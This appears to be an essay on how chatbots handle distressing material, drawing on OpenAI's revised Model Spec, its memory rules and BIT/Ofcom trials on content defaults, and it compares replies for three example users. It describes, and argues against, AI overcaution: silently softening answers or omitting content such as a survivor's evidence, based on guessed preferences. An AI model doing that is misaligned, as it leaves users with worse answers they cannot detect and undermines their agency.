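OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. The company also retired most of its detailed style rules so that tone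 would adapt to people's preferences.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The rewritten Spec limits that judgment. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it must not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

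The same reasoning would allow a chatbot to say that a witness's testimony is graphic and offer an outline instead, but not to leave out the testimony because the chatbot predicts the user will regret reading it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the rewrite, also emphasizes the user's decision. It gives "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason for having models follow a chain of command instead of choosing which instructions to obey. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own apps within those limits, and users direct the model within both. A charity could therefore tell its chatbot to put a short description above any account of abuse. In an app with no such instruction, the model should usually comply when a user writes "skip the disclaimers", since Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the defaults set at their level.

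The new rules on memory matter most for people who have once mentioned a trauma. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on this part of the Spec, lists several of them:

- The model should not use something it remembers "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience.
- It should not treat a one-off request as a permanent preference unless the user says it is one.
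- It should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.
- Users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization.

The last of these is a strong reason not to soften answers silently based on a guess. If the model infers a trauma from last month's messages and leaves the worst events out of an account of a war, the user gets a worse answer and can't tell. Under the Spec, the model should also respect the setting in which it learned something. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A survivor's disclosure of trauma needs at least as much protection.

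Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help in difficult cases. Cases involving distressing material are often difficult because a gentler answer may show more care, while a full one better respects the user's agency. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Good character may direct a model toward the right goal for a survivor, but the model still has to infer from a few typed words what that person would like to know.

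The Spec's rules are evidence of how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models don't yet fully follow them, so only audits can show how the models actually respond to users.

### Stored settings and defaults

Developers could avoid much of the guessing by letting users choose a setting once, such as "include graphic detail" or "keep descriptions brief". Social media platforms already offer similar settings, and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested how people use them in two trials with the British regulator Ofcom.

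In the sign-up trial that tested the description of "sensitive content" mentioned earlier, 15% of people switched to a feed with less of that content when the full feed was the default. When the reduced feed was the default, 42% ended up with it. BIT ran the second condition after the main trial and treats it as exploratory. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly a quarter of users would have kept whichever setting was the default.

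People then browsed the feed and could change their setting. Only about one in ten did, however strongly the default had influenced their original choice. This could mean that the setting suited them, but a quarter of users can't have strongly preferred both versions. BIT concludes that most people don't much care about getting such settings right, and suggests that they may prefer to skip a post or block an account when they need to.

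In the other trial, pop-up messages shown during browsing reminded people to check their settings. The reminders worked better when they appeared after people had seen something sensitive, rather than before, and when they emphasized how easy the change was, rather than inviting users to take control. Even with the best version, only 23% of people checked their settings.

Chatbot developers can draw two lessons from this, although both trials used a simulated feed. A setting left at its default is weak evidence of what a user wants, so developers shouldn't cite it as consent to softened answers. The best time to offer a choice is probably when difficult material comes up, since that is when people start to care. A user who writes "please don't describe the injuries" gives much better evidence than any default, because they made the request themselves.

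### Three requests

The options are easiest to compare using specific users. A student asks how the killing in the 1994 Rwandan genocide spread so fast. A woman wants help with a statement for a court order against her former husband, who strangled her. A man asks how the police caught a serial killer, after saying earlier in the conversation that he doesn't want graphic detail.

| Reply | Student | Survivor | User who wants no graphic detail |
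|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Good | Best | Ignores his request |
| Vague warning | Little use | No use | Doesn't do what he asked |
| One-line description | Useful for what the student may not expect | Unnecessary, since she wrote the account | Useful if a graphic fact is essential |
| Offered choice of detail | Useful after a complete short answer | Useful for decisions about her own text | Needed only if his request is unclear |
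| Disclosed softening | Only if the student asks for it | Only if she asks for it | Best |

The low ratings for vague warnings have the most support from trials. The case for one-line descriptions is based partly on trials, most of which used pictures. The ratings for plain answers, offered choices and disclosed softening are based on argument.

The student needs to read about the radio broadcasts that urged people to kill, the roadblocks where militias checked identity cards, the massacres in churches and the mass rapes. A student who asked about killing may not expect the rapes, so the chatbot can introduce that part with "The last paragraph covers sexual violence, which was widespread." It can then offer survivors' testimony to a student who wants more. If the chatbot left out the rapes and said so, it would be honest, but the student would have to ask again for information they need for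 the essay.

The survivor's draft includes the sentence "He had both hands round my neck and I wet myself." A chatbot trying to be kind might cut the second half. Losing bladder control can be a sign of how dangerous a strangling was, so the cut could weaken her case. She may also find it humiliating to have the sentence read out in court, which is a good reason to let her decide. The chatbot can keep the sentence and tell her, "I've left in that you wet yourself, because it may show how serious this was. You can take it out, or ask your lawyer or advocate first."

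The man who asked about the serial killer also asked the chatbot to leave out the injuries, so omitting them isn't paternalistic. The chatbot can describe the detective work and add "I've left out the injuries, as you asked." If the police linked the murders through a graphic detail, it can say only that the killer treated every victim's body in the same unusual way, so the story still makes sense.

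But his request shouldn't apply to every later conversation. Suppose three months later he uploads his brother's autopsy report and asks what it means. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot shouldn't assume that his preference about a murder case still applies, and the subject is too sensitive for it to guess. It can ask, "Do you want me to go through all the findings, or start with the cause of death?"
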